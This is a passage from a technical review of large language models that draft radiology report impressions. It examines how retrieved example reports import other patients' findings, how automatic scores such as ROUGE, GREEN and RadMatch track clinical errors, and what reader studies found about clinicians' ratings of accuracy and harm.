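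Clinical correctness was therefore not an outcome of the study. Sorin and colleagues write that they can't determine whether higher similarity meant better quality, correctness or safety. They also note that they divided the data by report and not by patient, so a search could retrieve an earlier scan of the same person, which may have raised the scores a little.

### How another patient's facts reach the draft

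Retrieval could also make a draft less accurate. The invented chest CT report describes a clot in the right lower lobe and a spiculated nodule in the left upper lobe. Suppose the search finds an old report with a clot and a nodule in the same places. The findings match closely, but the old report's impression contains four things that are false or unsuitable for the new patient.

| New patient | Retrieved impression | Effect if the model copies it |
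|---|---|---|
| Right ventricle not enlarged | "with right heart strain" | Doctors may consider riskier treatment for the clot |
| 14 mm nodule | "8 mm nodule" | The nodule seems less worrying |
| No earlier scan | "unchanged" | The nodule seems to have been stable for some time |
| Suspicious nodule that needs PET/CT or biopsy | "Repeat CT in 12 months" | A cancer has a year to grow |

A model can copy details from other patients' reports because it predicts each token from a prompt that contains those reports. After it writes "left upper lobe nodule", the correct size is in the new findings, but an example impression may give a different size after almost the same words, and the examples are there to encourage the model to imitate such impressions. Only the layout of the prompt indicates which patient a number belongs to. The more closely an example matches the new case, the harder a copied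 statement is to spot.

A researcher can test for this by drafting the same cases with no examples, with similar examples and with deliberately mismatched ones. The next step is to find the statements in each draft that the new findings don't support, and to count those that also appear in the supplied examples. Some overlap will be coincidence, since many chest reports mention the same few conditions. To estimate it, the researcher can compare the drafts written without examples with the reports they would have received. If $I$ is the share of drafts with an apparently imported statement and $I_0$ is the share in this control, then

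$$I - I_0$$

estimates how much of the problem is due to retrieval. *MMed-RAG* suggests a related measure. *MMed-RAG* (2024), which concerns medical models that take in images, calculates the share of wrong answers that had been right before the system added retrieved text.

### Counting errors in impressions

In *Enhancing LLMs for Impression Generation in Radiology Reports through a Multi-Agent System*, Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2024) at Massachusetts General Hospital ran part of this test on impression generation, without the mismatched examples. Their system, RadCouncil, uses embeddings to find the ten most similar reports among 1,800 chest X-ray reports and gives them to Llama 3.1-70B, which drafts the impression. A second copy of the model then compares the draft with the new findings and can ask for a revision.

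On 100 test reports, the full system raised ROUGE-L from 0.27 to 0.44. GPT-4o also scored the drafts out of 10, and its average score rose from 7.80 to 8.53 for style and from 7.93 to 8.77 for conciseness. The score for including the significant findings stayed at 8.51, the score for the diagnosis rose slightly from 8.15 to 8.24, and the score for consistency with the findings fell slightly.

The researchers then read all 100 cases themselves and looked for contradictions between findings and impression:

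| | No examples | Retrieved examples | Retrieved examples and reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an inconsistency | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Finding that the report doesn't support | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Wrong account of change over time | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong size or severity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong location | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A draft can have more than one problem. The number of drafts with an inconsistency rose from 2 without examples to 10 with them, an increase that is small in absolute terms but hard to explain by chance. An exact test for paired results gives a P value below 0.04, however many cases had an inconsistency both with and without examples. In at least eight of the ten cases where the draft written with examples had an inconsistency, the draft written without them had none.

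Many of the errors about change over time consisted of the word "unchanged", which the model added when the findings included no comparison with an earlier scan. The word is common in hospital X-ray reports because many patients have repeated scans. Adding it affects accuracy as well as style, because it means that somebody compared two scans. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt caused the inconsistencies. They didn't trace each error to a particular retrieved report, so the model may have invented some of them on its own.

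Their paper also has the best single example of retrieved reports improving accuracy. The findings were overinflated lungs, thickening around the airways and patchy opacities near the centre of the lungs. Without examples, the model suggested chronic bronchitis among other things and recommended a CT scan. With retrieved reports, it wrote "small airways disease including bronchiolitis and reactive airways disease", matching the radiologist's conclusion word for word, and no longer recommended a CT scan. The retrieved reports therefore changed the diagnosis and the recommendation as well as the wording.

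In another of their cases, the model failed to use the most valuable part of the example. The tip of a patient's breathing tube was at the point where the windpipe divides, which is usually too deep. The first retrieved report also described a tube that was too deep, and its impression opened with that fact. The model wrote only "Tubes as described above". The reviewing model accepted this as consistent with the findings, which it was, but a doctor who read only the impression wouldn't learn that the tube might need moving.

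### Deliberately mismatched reports

*When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) reports the complete test, with mismatched reports and a control for coincidence. The task was harder than summarising findings, because the model had to write reports from chest X-ray images. The study used LLaVA-1.5, a general image and text model with 7 billion parameters, on 100 MIMIC-CXR examinations. For each examination, the system retrieved three reports from a store of 400.

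| Reports in the prompt | Drafts with an imported finding | Clinical F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.201 |
| Similar | 76% | 0.402 |
| Mismatched | 98% | 0.043 |

Coincidence accounted for about 18%, so similar reports caused an excess of 58 percentage points and mismatched ones an excess of 80. Yet similar reports doubled the clinical score. Retrieval could make the drafts more accurate overall while filling them with other people's findings only because the model was so poor at reading X-rays to begin with. Without retrieved reports, it missed about 80% of what the radiologist had reported.

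Much of what the model took from the retrieved reports was copied word for word. When the prompt included similar reports, 95% of the drafts contained a run of at least eight words that matched a retrieved report and didn't appear in the radiologist's. One copied phrase, "right breast is absent", came from another patient's surgical history.

The rates are surely much lower for impressions, because a model that receives the findings as text already has the correct facts, while LLaVA had to extract them from an image. LLaVA was also an old, weak model, and the 100 examinations came from only 27 patients. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) found the same tendency in a range of models, including frontier ones, which could follow the supplied text even when the X-ray contradicted it. That study also used images. Nobody seems to have given a current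 model mismatched reports and asked it to write an impression from findings, although the experiment would be inexpensive.

### One distracting sentence

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of supplied text more broadly in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They gave 34 models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement. Choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error, and also as dangerous overconfidence if the model answered consistently when asked repeatedly.

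| Text supplied with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Correct explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same, plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages from one search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

The sixth condition, which filled the prompt with as much retrieved text as would fit, raised accuracy by only half a point over using no retrieved text.

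The distracting sentence barely affected accuracy but increased high-risk errors by about a third, which is only roughly two more questions in 200. The multi-step search gave more right answers than the single search, but also more high-risk errors. If the same happens with impressions, an average score could improve while dangerous errors increased.

Wind and colleagues explicitly warn against applying their error rates to free-text radiology reports. The retrieved text came from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, not from other patients' reports. A model that picks one of four or five options also cannot copy a measurement into its answer. The severity labels are uncertain too, because a second radiologist agreed with only 59.8% of the high-risk ones.

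### Choosing examples that are safer to copy

If a model copies from retrieved text, a hospital can control what is available to copy, for example by retrieving less. *AR-RRG*, which writes reports from X-rays, searches by anatomical region because retrieving a whole report also brings in findings from regions unrelated to the match. *RA-RRG* (2025) retrieves only key phrases. But in its error analysis, the factual score was 0.588 for the retrieved phrases and 0.585 for the finished report, so the language model passed on most of the search's mistakes.

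Another option is to reject unsuitable matches. A minimum similarity score didn't work for Idoko and colleagues, because nearly all the retrieved X-rays looked similar to the new one. Imported findings appeared in 84% of drafts in the most similar quarter and 80% in the least similar quarter. Of 28 X-rays with no abnormality, 24 retrieved at least one abnormal report. Requiring condition labels to agree worked much better. In a simulation, a loose version of this filter removed 61% of the unsupported findings from the retrieved reports and kept all of the useful coverage.

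Their filter used the correct labels for the new X-ray, which a real system wouldn't have. Software that drafts impressions could instead use labels that a program extracts from the findings before the model writes anything. A hospital could search by embedding and then discard any report whose labels contradict the new findings. ImpressionGPT's labels would be better suited to this filtering than to ranking. The filter would reject a report of heart strain for a patient without it only if strain were one of the labels, and it wouldn't screen out details such as an 8 mm nodule or the word "unchanged".

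## Whether automatic scores detect dangerous errors

Much of the evidence on drafted impressions, including the lung-clot study, consists of automatic scores that compare each draft with a radiologist's impression. Some newer scores are better at detecting clinical errors, but a draft can get a perfect score on ROUGE, the most common one, even if everything it says is wrong.

### Two reversed facts and a perfect score

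Lin introduced these scores in *ROUGE* (2004) because human evaluation was slow. Even a simple manual check of the summaries at one conference would have taken over 3,000 hours.

ROUGE-2 applies the ROUGE-1 calculation to pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. Suppose the reference contains $R_N$ sequences of $N$ words, the draft contains $D_N$, and they have $M_N$ in common. The version in common use is

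$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{2M_N}{R_N + D_N}$$

Lin's original formula divided the matches by $R_N$ alone, so extra words in the draft cost nothing. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words,

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{R_1 + D_1}$$

Here are a reference and two invented drafts:

> **Reference:** Small left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion.
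>
> **Reversed draft:** No left pneumothorax. Small pleural effusion.
>
> **Correct draft:** Small pneumothorax on the left without effusion.

| Score | Reversed draft | Correct draft |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 6 shared words, 12/12 = 1.0 | 4 shared words, 8/13 = 0.62 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2 shared pairs, 4/10 = 0.4 | No shared pairs, 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 4 words in order, 8/12 = 0.67 | 3 words in order, 6/13 = 0.46 |

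The reversed draft scores higher than the correct one on all three measures, but a doctor who trusted the reversed draft would miss the air around the lung and might look for fluid that isn't there.

Lin also describes a version of ROUGE-L for longer summaries, which combines the matches for each reference sentence from all the sentences in the draft. It matches "left pneumothorax" in one sentence of the reversed draft and "small" in the other, so "small left pneumothorax" gets full credit. The effusion also gets full credit, and the score rises from 0.67 to 1.0.

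### Scores that look for meaning or clinical content

BERTScore replaces each word with a list of numbers (a vector) that reflects its meaning in context. If the reference has $m$ words with vectors $r_i$ and the draft has $n$ words with vectors $d_j$, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(r_i, d_j) \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \cos(r_i, d_j)$$

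and the final score combines the two. The review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* gives the example of "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung", which could score high despite the different wording. It also warns that BERTScore may reward plausible but incorrect statements. The reversed draft would probably still do well, because every word in it also occurs in the reference and only the context differs.

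Label agreement, measured with CheXpert or its successor CheXbert, would catch the reversal, because the labels for pneumothorax and effusion would both differ. But a draft with "small right pneumothorax" would get a perfect score. Some studies calculate the score from all 14 labels and others from only five, according to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*.

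The labelling programs also make mistakes. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation*, Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained SRR-BERT to recognise 55 labels. On single statements that radiologists had reviewed, it scored 0.84 for accuracy (F1) and CheXbert scored 0.65, after the researchers had converted the new labels to CheXbert's 14. However, SRR-BERT scored only 0.19 on its label for a poorly positioned central line, which may need prompt correction.

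RadGraph converts each report into a network. As *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* explains, the nodes are clinical entities, such as an effusion or a lung, and the links are the relations between them. RadGraph counts the matching nodes and links, calculates an F1 score for each, and averages the two. It can therefore detect when a report names the wrong side, but it doesn't measure whether the error matters. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) makes this objection to every metric that returns a single number, because a dangerous error and a harmless one may lower the score by the same amount.

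Scores based on language models try to solve this by listing the errors. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a small open model on 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports that GPT-4 had annotated. It looks for six types of error:

- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison that the reference doesn't contain
- a missing comparison with an earlier scan

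It also judges whether each error is clinically significant, and the score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

All significant errors count equally. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, instead weight each abnormal finding at 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it needs action but isn't urgent, 0.25 if it is minor and 0 if it is expected or benign. The weight can depend on the patient, so calcium in the aorta counts for nothing at 75 but may count at 25. If the matched findings have no errors of detail and outweigh any false ones, the score is

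$$\frac{\text{weight of matched findings} - \text{weight of false findings}}{\text{weight of findings in the reference}}$$

CRIMSON was designed for chest X-rays, but the invented chest CT report shows how it differs from GREEN. If the embolism has a weight of 1 and the nodule 0.5, CRIMSON would give 0.33 to a draft that omits the embolism and 0.67 to one that omits the nodule. GREEN would give both drafts 0.5.

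### How closely the scores agree with radiologists

Researchers usually test a score with Kendall's tau, which compares how the score and radiologists' error counts rank pairs of drafts. A tau of 1 means the two rankings always agree, and 0 means they are unrelated.

For years the main test of automatic scores was ReXVal, in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 candidate reports for 50 chest X-rays. Ostmeier and colleagues reported that the correlation with the radiologists' error counts (Kendall's tau) was 0.56 for ROUGE-L and 0.63 for GREEN, compared with 0.81 between radiologists. These figures are limited evidence that ROUGE-L can substitute for a radiologist, because the candidates were reports on other patients, not drafts by a model. *ReEvalMed* (2025) also argues that a high correlation with ReXVal isn't enough to show that a score is clinically reliable.

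*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores on three more sets of reports. RadEvalExpert has 624 drafts that three models wrote from chest X-rays. RadPref has 200 model-written chest X-ray reports, and MetricEval-BodyCT has 300 CT reports with errors inserted by a language model. The first column below covers all errors, and the others cover only significant ones.

| Score | ReXVal | RadEvalExpert | RadPref | MetricEval-BodyCT |
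|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Between radiologists | 0.81 | – | 0.77 | 0.40 |

On RadEvalExpert, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and RadGraph are almost unrelated to the number of significant errors. Baharoon and colleagues found that ROUGE-L had a tau of 0.54 to 0.67 with significant errors on ReXVal, so the switch from all errors to significant ones doesn't explain the drop. The type of draft is a more likely reason. ReXVal's drafts are reports on other patients, which tend to differ in wording as well as in facts, while RadEvalExpert's are written by models, which can use all the usual words and still get a fact wrong.

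Corbière and colleagues also tested the draft's word count as if it were a score. It reached 0.59 on ReXVal, slightly better than ROUGE-L, and 0.24 on RadEvalExpert, where only RadMatch did clearly better.

Few of these results concern impressions. RadEvalExpert includes 60 impressions, each with three drafts. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which published the set, reported that BERTScore and ROUGE agreed best with the radiologists on impressions, at 0.225 and 0.215. Corbière and colleagues reran the comparison and got 0.05 and 0.06. They don't explain the difference, but Xu and colleagues note that published studies have computed BERTScore with different models and settings. Both pairs of scores are low, whereas RadMatch scored 0.46.

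Xu and colleagues also checked which types of significant error each score tracked. Label scores tracked omissions fairly well, at about 0.5, and GREEN reached 0.25. No score reliably tracked false findings, wrong locations, wrong severity or invented comparisons with earlier scans. These include the errors that retrieved reports seem to cause, such as a finding from another patient or an unjustified "unchanged". In the 2026 rerun, RadMatch did better on false findings, wrong locations and invented comparisons, but no score reliably tracked wrong severity.

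### What RadMatch changes

RadMatch uses a language model to split both reports into individual findings, match them and grade the differences. It then counts the significant errors. Each counted error is tied to a particular finding, so a radiologist can check it.

Three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions for 60 studies, mostly CT. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors as real but disagreed more with RadMatch about which were significant. Of 100 errors that RadMatch had called significant, they agreed on 75. They also identified 13 significant errors that it had missed or called insignificant, so RadMatch had flagged 75 of the 88 errors they considered significant, or 85%. That figure may be too high, because the radiologists saw RadMatch's decisions before making their own.

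When Corbière and colleagues compared only drafts of the same report, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON on RadEvalExpert shrank from 0.27 to 0.10. Asking the same language model for an error count in a single step worked about as well on most of the tests, so RadMatch's more elaborate method mainly makes the count easier to check.

A stronger language model may not help much either. RadMatch's results barely changed when GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 replaced the open model Gemma 4 31B. On the CT reports, RadMatch already agrees with radiologists on which errors are significant about as well as they agree with each other.

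Scores also tend to do well on tests their own developers designed. CRIMSON passed all 30 cases in a test by its developers, Baharoon and colleagues, while GREEN passed 10 and ROUGE-L passed 2. RadMatch's lead is more convincing because it holds on three sets that other groups created.

### One radiologist's impression as the answer key

All these scores treat the radiologist's impression as correct and complete. Lin expected several people to summarise the same text, so that ROUGE could compare a generated summary with each version and keep the best score, but a hospital report normally has only one impression.

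A good draft can lose points because it differs from the radiologist's impression. For example, one radiologist may recommend a PET/CT scan for a suspicious nodule where another would go straight to a biopsy. Scores based on language models are less affected by differences in wording, but they may still count a different recommendation as an error.

The opposite problem, in which the reference impression itself omits a finding, is more dangerous. Suppose the radiologist in the invented case had described the nodule in the findings but forgotten it in the impression. A draft with the same omission would get full marks. A draft that mentioned the nodule would lose points on ROUGE, and GREEN or RadMatch could count the nodule as a false finding. The low accuracy ratings that some radiologists' impressions received in the San Francisco study suggest that such references exist. Corbière and colleagues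 describe a similar case in which RadMatch counted a catheter as an unsupported finding. The patient was on a breathing tube, and the researchers concede that a radiologist might judge that the catheter was there and the original report had left it out.

The alternative is to check the draft against the findings. RadFact, another score based on a language model, splits two reports into short statements and checks whether each report supports the other's statements. Software could do the same with a draft impression and the findings it came from. The first measure would be

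$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{draft statements that the findings support}}{\text{all draft statements}}$$

This catches a fabrication even when the radiologist's impression contains the same one, and it doesn't penalise a different but valid choice of words. But it can't catch an omission. A draft of the invented report that read only "Acute pulmonary embolism in the right lower lobe" would have perfect support despite leaving out the possible cancer. That requires a separate measure:

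$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{important findings that the draft conveys}}{\text{all important findings}}$$

Coverage would be 1/2 here, because the draft conveys the embolism but not the nodule. The hard part is deciding which findings are important. If every finding counted as important, the draft would also lose points for correctly leaving out the worn spine.

Whether the findings support an impression is also hard to judge, because an impression is partly interpretation. A strict checker would reject "embolism" as an interpretation of filling defects, and Sun and colleagues' consistency score might do the same. A lenient checker might accept "metastasis" for a nodule that the findings describe only as solid and spiculated. Neither would detect items listed in the wrong order or mistakes in the findings themselves.

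### The RadVLM assessment

In *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, Alzughaibi (August 2026) examined whether an impression that resembles the radiologist's indicates that the rest of the report is accurate. Alzughaibi tested RadVLM, an open model for chest X-rays, on 3,000 cases from OpenI. The model wrote findings from each image, then an impression based on those findings. Alzughaibi used BERTScore to compare the model's impressions with the radiologists', and RadGraph to compare its findings with theirs.

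BERTScore and the RadGraph score were weakly correlated (0.178), so differences in one would account for about 3% of the variation in the other. A rise of 0.10 in BERTScore went with a rise of only about 0.03 in the RadGraph score, which averaged 0.251. The two scores had no clear relationship in the third of cases with the longest impressions.

This evidence about dangerous errors is indirect because the two measures are automatic, depend on a single radiologist's report, and apply to different sections. RadGraph's mistakes would also weaken any correlation. The study does show that fluent, familiar wording in an impression is weak evidence that RadVLM described the X-ray correctly.

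One radiologist also reviewed 100 of the cases. About 41 contained generic phrasing, 23 missed a subtle abnormality, 6 had a finding on the wrong side and 5 had a reversed negation or level of certainty. These rates don't transfer to software that drafts an impression from a radiologist's written findings, because RadVLM reads images and many of its errors probably came from misreading the X-ray.

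One published example contains an error that text-only software could make. RadVLM's findings described a large right pleural effusion and mentioned no earlier scan, but its impression reported "an increase in the right pleural effusion". The model had received a single image, which can't show an increase. Zeng and colleagues' text-only drafts contain the same kind of error, an unjustified "unchanged".

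### Which safety claims the scores can support

The case for automatic scores is mostly practical. According to Ostmeier and colleagues, ROUGE takes about 0.015 seconds per report, so it could score the 35,124 test reports from the San Francisco study's home hospital in about nine minutes. GREEN would need about ten hours on one processor. No hospital could ask radiologists to read all those reports every time it changed a prompt.

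ROUGE also gives the same result each time, but scores based on language models can vary between runs. CRIMSON gave the same score every time for only half of the RadEvalExpert drafts. RadMatch did so for 99.5% of those drafts but only 76% of the CT reports. RadMatch's average count also depends on which language model it uses, so a hospital has to keep using the same model to compare results over time.

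Automatic scores are most useful for comparing versions of a system. A sudden fall in the average score, like the one for ultrasound at the second San Francisco hospital, is a good reason to investigate. Lin also tested ROUGE on whole systems, comparing their average scores with the average marks that people gave them. Those marks measured how much of the content a summary covered, and Lin didn't test whether ROUGE could find a false statement in a single summary.

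A rare error barely changes an average score, though. In a 41-word impression, the average length in Phadke and colleagues' study, one wrong word lowers ROUGE-1 by about 0.024. If a new version writes the wrong side in 1% of its drafts, its average score falls by only about 0.00024. Retrieved examples raised GPT-4o's ROUGE-1 by about 0.1 in the lung-clot study, roughly 400 times as much, so even a small improvement in style would mask the new error.

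A score also becomes less informative once developers train a model to maximise it. According to Corbière and colleagues, one group that used GREEN as a training reward produced reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly because of repetition. ImpressionGPT's loop has a similar weakness because it selects drafts by ROUGE-1.

ROUGE and BERTScore can therefore support a claim that drafts are close to a radiologist's wording, but not a claim that they are safe. Label agreement can support a claim that one version misses fewer of the listed conditions than another. Error counts produced by a language model can support a broader claim that one version makes fewer significant errors, provided both versions are tested on the same reports and radiologists have checked a sample of the counts.

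To claim that dangerous errors are rare, a hospital also needs to know what share of them the score detects. Call this share $s$. If the score finds no dangerous errors in $n$ drafts, the upper limit on the true rate rises from $3/n$ to about

$$\frac{3}{s \times n}$$

With RadMatch's 85% and 3,000 drafts, the limit is about one in 850, compared with one in 1,000 for a perfect detector. But the 85% was measured on whole reports that models generated from images, and it relied on radiologists who had already seen RadMatch's answers. A hospital would have to measure $s$ again on its own drafted impressions, with radiologists who hadn't seen the score's results.

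## What clinicians find when they rate impressions for errors and harm

Automatic scores can count the differences between two impressions, but they are poor at identifying which differences could hurt a patient. In reader studies, clinicians judge this by rating drafted and human impressions, usually without knowing which is which. On average, good drafts get about the same ratings as radiologists' impressions, or slightly lower ones, as in the San Francisco study. Average ratings are much less useful for assessing dangerous errors, because these errors are rare and raters often disagree about which impressions contain one.

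### Radiologists and referring doctors give different answers

*Evaluating GPT-4 on Impressions Generation in Radiology Reports* (Sun, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test on 50 public chest X-rays. One senior radiologist and three trainees dictated the reports. GPT-4 received the findings and an instruction to write a one-line impression, with no examples. Three other radiologists and two referring doctors then rated the dictated impressions and GPT-4's on five-point scales.

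The radiologists rated the human impressions as more coherent, more complete, more consistent with the findings and less likely to cause harm. They objected that GPT-4 made unsupported statements, left out important information and created an illusion of certainty. The referring doctors, however, found GPT-4's impressions more coherent and less harmful than the human ones. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001), but a P value doesn't show how large they were.

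The prompt may explain some of the omissions, since one line leaves little room for a second finding. The disagreement between radiologists and referring doctors is harder to dismiss, because it appeared again in 2026 with a different model and type of scan. This may be because referring doctors mistake false certainty for clarity. When "possible" becomes "probable", a radiologist recognises an error, but a referring doctor may find the sentence more helpful. If so, referring doctors' ratings are good evidence of whether an impression is usable but weaker evidence of whether it is true.

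### GPT-4 with similar past cases

The best-known reader study tested a form of dynamic prompting. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) compared eight models on four kinds of clinical summary, including radiology impressions. They fine-tuned the open models with a memory-saving version of LoRA, and they filled every model's prompt with the past cases whose embeddings were closest to the new one.

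On OpenI, fine-tuning usually worked better for the stronger open models than including one similar example in the prompt. With enough examples in the prompt, most models outperformed the best fine-tuned model. GPT-4 did best overall when given as many similar examples as would fit, although an earlier fine-tuned model from the same group had a higher ROUGE-L score on MIMIC-III, a set of CT and MRI reports (38.7 versus 34.5).

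Five radiologists then compared GPT-4's impressions with the originals for the same 100 reports, without knowing which was which. The originals averaged 44 tokens, much longer than the usual impression in OpenI or MIMIC-CXR, so many of the cases were probably CT or MRI scans. Scores in the table range from −10 to 10, and positive scores favour GPT-4.

| Question | Average | Range across the five radiologists |
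|---|---|---|
| Which is more complete? | 2.8 | 0.8 to 4.7 |
| Which has less false information? | 1.7 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| Which has less unimportant information? | 0.0 | −1.7 to 1.2 |

All five leaned towards GPT-4 on completeness and correctness, and the average preference was statistically significant for both. GPT-4's impressions were about as long as the radiologists', so length alone doesn't explain its advantage in completeness. In one published example, the radiologist confused left and right and GPT-4 did not.

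This is the best evidence from readers that dynamic prompting can produce good impressions. It doesn't show how much the similar examples contributed, because the radiologists never saw impressions that GPT-4 wrote without them.

People usually quote a different result from the study, that the model's summaries were equivalent to the experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. Those figures combine radiology with patients' questions and hospital progress notes, so two-thirds of the comparisons did not involve impressions.

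Van Veen and colleagues told the readers to disregard recommendations for further studies and references to earlier scans, because GPT-4 had no earlier scans to work from. That was fair to GPT-4, but follow-up advice is part of what a referring doctor needs from an impression. An unjustified "unchanged" is also one of the errors that became more common when Zeng and colleagues added retrieved reports. If the readers applied the instruction to both versions, they did not count this kind of error against GPT-4.

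### What the harm figures measured

Van Veen and colleagues also studied possible harm, which few researchers had done. They used the cases where readers had seen a clear difference in completeness or correctness, 27 from radiology and 44 from progress notes. They told doctors which summary was better and asked them to imagine that a colleague used the worse one. The doctors rated the extent of possible harm (none, mild or moderate, severe or death) and its likelihood (low, medium or high).

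The human summaries did slightly worse, at 14% for likelihood of harm against 12% for GPT-4's, and 22% for extent of harm against 16%. These figures assume that every case without a clear difference was harmless. If GPT-4 and the radiologist both left the nodule out of the invented chest CT report, their impressions would be equally incomplete, so the case would never reach the harm question and would count as safe. The percentages therefore compare the two writers but don't estimate how often either one endangers a patient.

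GPT-4 also fabricated information less often than the human experts in the study. It invented information in 5% of samples, compared with 12% for the experts. It changed a fact in 2%, compared with 4%, and misinterpreted something ambiguous in 6%, compared with 9%. These figures also cover several tasks, and for radiology they may be unfair to the human writer. Information counted as invented if nobody could infer it from the input text, but a radiologist has also seen the scan and may have spoken to the referring doctor, so some of their "inventions" could be true.

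In a progress note, one reader found a urinary tract infection that the source didn't support and assumed the model had made it up, but the human expert had written it. Without blinding, that reader might have judged the model's errors more harshly than people's throughout the study.

Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, and found only one that analysed risks to patients. They dispute that study's claim that language models outperform medical experts, arguing that its design and evaluation don't support the claim.

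### The Moffitt study

Phadke and colleagues asked a wider range of clinicians. They took 50 abdominal radiology reports from each of four radiologists at the Moffitt Cancer Center, all of them on CT scans of cancer patients and all from before the hospital used drafting software. Each of the 200 reports had three impressions:

- the radiologist's original
- a draft from Rad AI's custom model, fine-tuned on two to five years of that radiologist's reports
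- a draft from GPT-4.1

Both models received the findings, the reason for the scan and the imaging protocol. The four radiologists rated the impressions for their own cases, at least six months after the last scan in the study. Three other radiologists and three oncologists rated 80 cases each. None of the ten knew who or what had written an impression, and each chose a favourite for every case they rated. The shares below are calculated from the differences the study reports.

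| Raters | Original | Custom model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists who wrote the originals | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Other radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

In every group, the gap between the original impressions and the custom model's was small enough to be due to chance. That is a good result for the custom model, especially among the radiologists who wrote the originals, because they might have recognised their own phrasing. Both groups of radiologists clearly rejected GPT-4.1's drafts, while the oncologists had no clear preference.

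The ratings suggest that the radiologists disliked the length of GPT-4.1's drafts. The scores here are out of 3.

| | Original | Custom model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 41 | 34 | 75 |
| Conciseness, original authors | 2.75 | 2.84 | 1.30 |
| Conciseness, other radiologists | 2.72 | 2.80 | 1.36 |
| Correctness, original authors | 2.85 | 2.88 | 2.87 |
| Correctness, other radiologists | 2.80 | 2.85 | 2.88 |
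| Completeness, original authors | 2.87 | 2.74 | 2.95 |
| Completeness, other radiologists | 2.73 | 2.66 | 2.91 |

GPT-4.1's drafts scored as well as the others for correctness and slightly better for completeness. Raters left comments on 150 of their 680 assessments. Half of the reasons they gave were about the level of detail, and only 12% were about recommendations or clinical inference. The custom model's drafts were the shortest, and the radiologists who wrote the original impressions found them slightly less complete than their own.

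The oncologists rated GPT-4.1's drafts as slightly clearer than the other two but no more useful. Oncologists may welcome detail that a radiologist regards as clutter. If a hospital lets only radiologists choose its software, the impressions could therefore suit radiologists better than the people who read them.

### Why the study doesn't test dynamic prompting

Rad AI sells the custom model, and some of the study's authors work there. Blind rating makes it hard for that interest to influence the scores, but doesn't prevent it from influencing the choice of what to compare. The custom model was trained on years of reports by the same radiologists who then rated its impressions. GPT-4.1 received a zero-shot prompt with over a dozen pieces of advice on writing impressions but no examples from Moffitt.

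Examples in the prompt are known to reduce wordiness, the fault that radiologists penalised most. In the Beijing study of lung cancer reports, even random examples made the chest CT drafts much more concise. Similar examples by the same radiologist might have done more. Phadke and colleagues acknowledge that better prompting or added context could change the comparison. Their results support the claim that a custom model can write impressions that other clinicians rate as highly as radiologists' own. They are weak evidence that a hospital needs a custom model, because the study didn't test the cheaper alternative of prompting with examples.

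### How a low average can hide a severe rating

All ten clinicians also rated the likelihood and extent of possible harm from 1 to 3, where 1 means little or none. Average ratings ranged from 1.01 to 1.14 for likelihood and from 1.05 to 1.21 for extent. Phadke and colleagues describe these ratings as uniformly low, which is true of the averages.

Two sets of 200 impressions can have the same average score for extent of harm even if only one set contains impressions that could do the worst kind of harm on the scale. If four impressions get a 2 and the rest get a 1, the average is 1.02. The average is also 1.02 if two impressions get a 3, the worst score, and the rest get a 1.

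The published standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings spread, make it possible to estimate how many top ratings there were. If $\mu$ is the average on a scale from 1 to 3 and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the share of ratings at 3 is

$$p_3 = \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - 1)^2 - (\mu - 1)}{2}$$

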